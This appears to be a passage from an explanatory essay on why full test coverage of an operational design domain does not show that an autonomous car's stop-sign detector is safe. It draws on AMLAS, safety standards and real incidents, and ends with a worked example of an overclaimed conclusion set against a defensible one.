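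The number of recordings needed to find an unknown category depends on how common the category is, which the team has to assume. A category that makes up 0.1% of traffic needs about 3,000 independent recordings for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If there are 100 such categories, the same chance of recording all of them requires about 7,600. The team can then claim that it has probably recorded every category that common, but it can claim nothing about rarer ones. The network can also only group recordings by the inputs it receives. Roßberg and colleagues gave theirs the positions and speeds of vehicles, so it could not have formed a category for dirty windscreens, however much data they collected.

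### Two images in the same cell

Even with a perfect list, a team tests only a few images from each cell. In ordinary software, testers justify this with the *uniformity hypothesis* of partition testing. In Wiesbrock's account, testers divide the possible inputs until any two test cases from the same class are equally suitable for finding a given error. The hypothesis is plausible for the program that hands control back below 80 metres of visibility, because it runs the same instructions at 120 metres as at 150.

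A neural network runs nearly the same calculation for every image, and only the numbers differ. A tester who knows that two images pass through the same code therefore cannot tell whether both answers will be right. Koopman's slides show an extreme case from a 2013 study, in which changes too small for a person to notice made a network stop recognising a picture of a bus. Those changes were calculated to fool the network, so they are unlikely to arise by chance on a road, but they show that a network can fail on an image that looks just like one it handles correctly.

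Ordinary surroundings can also affect detection. The same slides show a detector that missed a person standing next to a light pole. The usual ODD features, such as weather, light and road type, would be the same in an image taken a few steps further on.

This is why Wiesbrock asks instead for an equal failure rate throughout each class. For a detector that always gives the same answer to the same image, this rate describes a group of images and depends on which images are in the group.

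Take the easiest cell in the stop-sign table, with a clean, uncovered sign in clear daylight. Suppose one sign in ten stands in front of red brick, where the detector misses 40% of them. It misses 1% of the others. The failure rate for the cell is

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1% = 4.9%,

which meets the 95% requirement. In a town where half the signs stand in front of brick, the same cell has a failure rate of 20.5%. The table has no entry for the background, so the coverage report is identical in both towns.

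A test set can miss a small group completely. If 2% of the signs in a cell have a feature that always makes the detector fail, a random set of 59 images from that cell has a 30% chance of containing none of them.

If the team draws its images from a cell at random, as the car would encounter them, the test gives a valid estimate of the average failure rate in that cell, even if the cell is not uniform. But the estimate applies only to the average, and only if the car will operate in similar places. Random sampling is also hard for the rarest cells, where the team may have to stage or alter images.

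The team can make better use of the hypothesis by looking for evidence against it. Suppose the detector misses 10 of 200 development images from the easy cell, and 8 of the misses are among the 20 images of signs in front of brick. If failures were spread evenly, only about one miss would be among those 20. The team has found a new dimension, the background, and can add it to its table. An uneven cell often means that the list of dimensions is incomplete, so the failures inside a cell are the best place to look for features that nobody listed. This check cannot find a feature that is absent from all the images.

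### Realism, requirements and staying inside the ODD

The other three premises are easier to check, but they fail too.

In Paterson and colleagues' worked example, the car will drive in the UK, but the images come from Germany and from a different camera than the car's. The engineers say the two cameras have the same resolution and perform comparably, and they remove signs that don't exist on British roads. This reasonably addresses the camera and the signs, but the hedges, walls and road markings behind the signs are still German. For artificial fog or rain, the team needs to compare the images with paired real ones for each condition.

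A detector can also meet its requirement while the car does something dangerous. Koopman gives two scenes, each with a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a person rests a hand on a fixed signpost, and the car should stop, let the person cross, then drive on. In the other, a construction worker holds the pole, and the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A detector that draws a perfect box around both signs meets its requirement, but the car may still drive into the roadworks. Paterson and colleagues mention a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving a motorway. If the detector detects the sign but gets its position wrong, the car may brake sharply on the main carriageway.

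Overall figures can hide who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen argue that an acceptably safe vehicle must meet several criteria at once. It should be safer than comparable human driving, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and not drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person. A vehicle whose detector performs well on average but poorly at junctions near schools could meet the first criterion and still shift risk onto vulnerable people.

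People usually reply that these questions belong in the safety case for the whole car, not in a test of one component. They are right, as long as the team uses the test only to conclude whether the detector meets its requirement, and not to draw conclusions about safety in general.

While driving, the car can check some conditions to tell whether it is still inside the ODD. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector approved only for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when the light falls below the stated level. This works only for listed conditions that a sensor can measure.

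The conditions and the software also change after the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025) notes that earlier experience could be invalidated by any change in the operating environment or any software update, which may come weekly. A team working on stop-sign recognition can rerun its tests after each update, but it will have more trouble noticing that a town has started using a new kind of reflective sign.

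### Failures in real use

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. According to Ryan and McDermid, who cite the 2019 report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system repeatedly changed its classification of her, lost the information about her path, and didn't warn the distracted safety driver.

People and bicycles are both ordinary sights on a road, and Koopman remarks that a pedestrian in the road should be expected. The uniformity premise failed most clearly, because the system classified the same person differently during a single approach. The crash also shows that meeting a requirement for single images is not enough for safety, since a car needs a stable track of where a person is going. Koopman also concludes that safety depended on keeping the human driver engaged, because the car was still under test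 and failures were likely.

Engineers applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. The system was in clinical trials and clinical use when Paterson and colleagues wrote about it in 2025. During deployment, hazards emerged that nobody had identified during design. In one, the system correctly classified a sample as positive but marked too small an area on the accompanying tissue map. A test that required only a correct classification would have counted this as a success. The discovery led the engineers to re-evaluate their original hazard analysis.

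Waymo's robotaxis have had trouble stopping for school buses, a condition everybody knew about, so an incomplete list of conditions was not the problem. Koopman cites a *WIRED* report of 29 March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train the cars to stop for the buses. If the account is right, examples of a condition did not produce reliable behaviour when the condition came up again, so uniformity is again the premise most likely to have failed. Koopman regards the cause as unresolved but suspects *end-to-end* learning, in which one network handles everything from the sensors to the driving, because it is hard to tell which data would correct an unwanted behaviour.

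These accounts show that the premises fail in real systems, and that the missing factor is often not another combination of weather and light. None of them states how well the developers' test data covered the conditions, so they can't show that a team with full coverage was misled.

### How AMLAS uses test data in an argument

In a sound safety case, the coverage report is one piece of evidence among several. The AMLAS verification argument starts with the claim that the model meets a particular safety requirement. The team may support this claim by testing, mathematical proof or both, and has to justify its choice. If it uses testing, the argument needs four separate claims.

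| Claim | Evidence for the stop-sign detector | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification was independent of development | The log of who had access to the images, and every run | Developers chose among 20 versions by their verification scores |
| The test results meet the requirement | Scores for each condition, with their uncertainty | A pass that rests on an unweighted average |
| The test data are sufficient | The coverage report, the experts' cases and the reasons for leaving out features | Failures that cluster around an unlisted feature |
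| The test platform represents the car | Results from the car's own computer and camera | A compressed model that scores lower |

Coverage appears in only one row, and full coverage is not enough to satisfy even that row. Paterson and colleagues also ask whether the data can verify the *intent* of the requirement in the operating context. A team could achieve full coverage for "50% obscuration" by pasting a grey rectangle over half of each sign, but the requirement was meant to ensure that the system finds signs behind branches, snow and parked vans.

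It is easy to overlook that a model may perform differently on the platform where it will run. In the worked example, the developers build the detector with one software library, but the car needs a lighter version of that library, which stores the network's numbers less precisely. This can make the detector worse. If it scores 0.91 on the developers' machines but 0.89 on the car, it fails the requirement of 0.90. The engineers therefore repeat the verification on the car's hardware.

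A team that uses mathematical proof must similarly show both that the proof holds and that its equations represent the real model and its environment. Paterson and colleagues recommend looking for such additional forms of verification because complete coverage is unlikely.

AMLAS does not settle how much evidence is enough. The open questions Paterson and colleagues list include how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective and how to keep verification evidence valid throughout a system's life. They support the method mostly with an illustrative example and case studies. The method's main benefit is that a reviewer can see which claim each piece of evidence supports and which claims lack evidence.

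### Dealing with the risk that testing leaves

Safety standards have traditionally concentrated on hazards that engineers have identified. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that this is too narrow once a vehicle operates without a human driver in an open world. Three more recent standards deal with part of the problem:

- **ISO 21448** sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the known hazardous ones, and also search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.
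- **ISO/PAS 8800** covers AI components in road vehicles. It asks for an argument that such a component is safe, and for measures to keep that argument valid after release.
- **UL 4600** sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product has to address. It expects the maker to track in the field whether the assumptions behind the case still hold.

Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with a standard for the wider system, such as ISO 21448, because AMLAS covers only the component.

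Searching for unknown cases requires data that nobody designed. Koopman notes that test tracks and simulators only test what somebody has thought of. Public roads produce surprises, but testing there is expensive, can be dangerous, and mostly finds the easy ones. With a random log of drives, the team can at least use the share of kinds of case seen only once to judge whether the search is finding fewer new kinds.

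Koopman's slides describe a *doer and checker* design for handling the surprises that remain. The machine-learning component does the driving, and a much simpler conventional program checks that the car stays within limits known to be safe. Engineers can make those limits narrower than necessary to keep the checker simple. The design works well for limiting speed or steering. It is harder to apply to perception, because the checker can't detect that a sign is missing from the detector's output without another source of information, such as an up-to-date map of junctions.

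The car may also be able to detect when it is in conditions it can't handle. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the inputs with the training data and using the model's own confidence, but Koopman warns that learned models tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) uses failure rates from tests to improve the warnings that such monitoring gives on the road. Results from hard conditions can therefore also improve monitoring, but they can't supply a failure rate for a condition that nobody tested.

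The team can narrow the operational design domain to exclude measurable conditions, such as the thickest fog, where test results are poor or missing. It can't exclude conditions it doesn't know about, so it can also start with a few cars in one town at low speed and expand only when the logs contain few new kinds of scene.

*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes an argument based on such field feedback. The operator monitors unusual situations aggressively and responds to near misses before a similar case causes a loss. The argument is convincing if the same kinds of problem recur and the first occurrence is usually harmless. In Koopman's world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, most problems are new, so fixing one does little to prevent others.

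Koopman and colleagues add that the safety argument must account for edge cases that occur together. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each need help from a remote assistant once every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes. On average, between three and four assistants are busy at any time. Then a power cut, one of Koopman's examples, turns off the traffic lights, and 300 cars need help at once. Ten assistants would take an hour to handle all the requests. A failure rate measured on independent images does not show how likely cars are to need help at the same time.

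Remote help also fails if the car doesn't detect that it needs help, or if the remote assistant has too little time, misjudges the scene or makes some other mistake. Koopman still considers remote help essential for robotaxis that operate outside very restricted conditions, and wants companies to treat the assistants as part of the safety system.

### An overclaimed conclusion and a defensible one

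With every cell full and every sign found, the stop-sign team might write:

> The test data cover 100% of the operational design domain, and the detector passed in every cell. It is therefore safe in all permitted conditions.

The second sentence depends on all five premises, and the team has mentioned none of them. The first is wrong as well, because the data cover the table and not the domain. A defensible version is longer and claims less. Suppose the team's images of the thickest fog are artificial, and it has the log of 1,000 signs described above:

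In each of the 1,728 combinations in the current table, the detector found the sign in all 59 images, each of a different sign and none seen by the developers. The tests ran on the car's own computer. If the images are a fair sample of a combination, a detector that finds 95% of signs or fewer would pass that combination's test less than 5% of the time. All images with visibility below 150 metres contain artificial fog, so the team regards that range as untested and the car will not drive itself in it. The table does not include the sign's background or dirt on the windscreen. In a random log of 1,000 signs from the two towns where the car will operate, 4% were the only sign recorded in their conditions, so the car can be expected to meet about one sign in 25 in conditions that the log does not contain. To limit the consequences of missing a sign, the car slows down at every junction on its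 map, whether or not the detector finds one. These results support the detection requirement for this version of the detector, this camera and these towns. Whether the car then stops in time needs separate evidence.
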